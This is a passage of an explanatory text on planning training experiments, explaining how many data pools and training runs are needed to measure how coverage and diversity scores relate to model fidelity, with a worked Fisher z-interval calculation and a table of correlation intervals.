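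The developer should build several pools of each kind, because any one pool may have quirks. Five of each requires 20 training runs. If fidelity varies between pools of the same kind with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average effect of coverage has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03, so an effect of 0.24 would be clear. The training time is manageable, since Lee and colleagues needed about a day to train Janus on nearly ten times as many examples.

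### How many pools a correlation needs

Twenty runs can show whether coverage matters, but they are not enough to find out which diversity score predicts fidelity best. That requires a correlation across many pools with different scores, and correlations from small samples are very imprecise. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r from n pools is to convert it to

> z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

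which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3). Suppose a developer trains models on 12 pools and finds a correlation of 0.5. Then z is 0.549 and its standard error is 1 ÷ √9 = 0.333. The interval for z runs from 0.549 − 1.96 × 0.333 = −0.104 to 0.549 + 1.96 × 0.333 = 1.203. Converted back to correlations, this is −0.10 to 0.83, so the score could be useless or excellent.

| Number of pools | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.5 |
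|---|---|
| 4 | −0.89 to 0.99 |
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 60 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

Comparing two scores is even harder. With 12 pools, a correlation of 0.7 has an interval of 0.21 to 0.91, which includes most of the interval for 0.5. Training five models on each pool makes the estimate of that pool's fidelity more precise, but there are still only 12 diversity scores to compare with fidelity, not 60.

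The choice of pools matters as much as their number. A few extremely repetitive pools could inflate the correlation, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so the pools should cover only the range a developer would realistically choose from.
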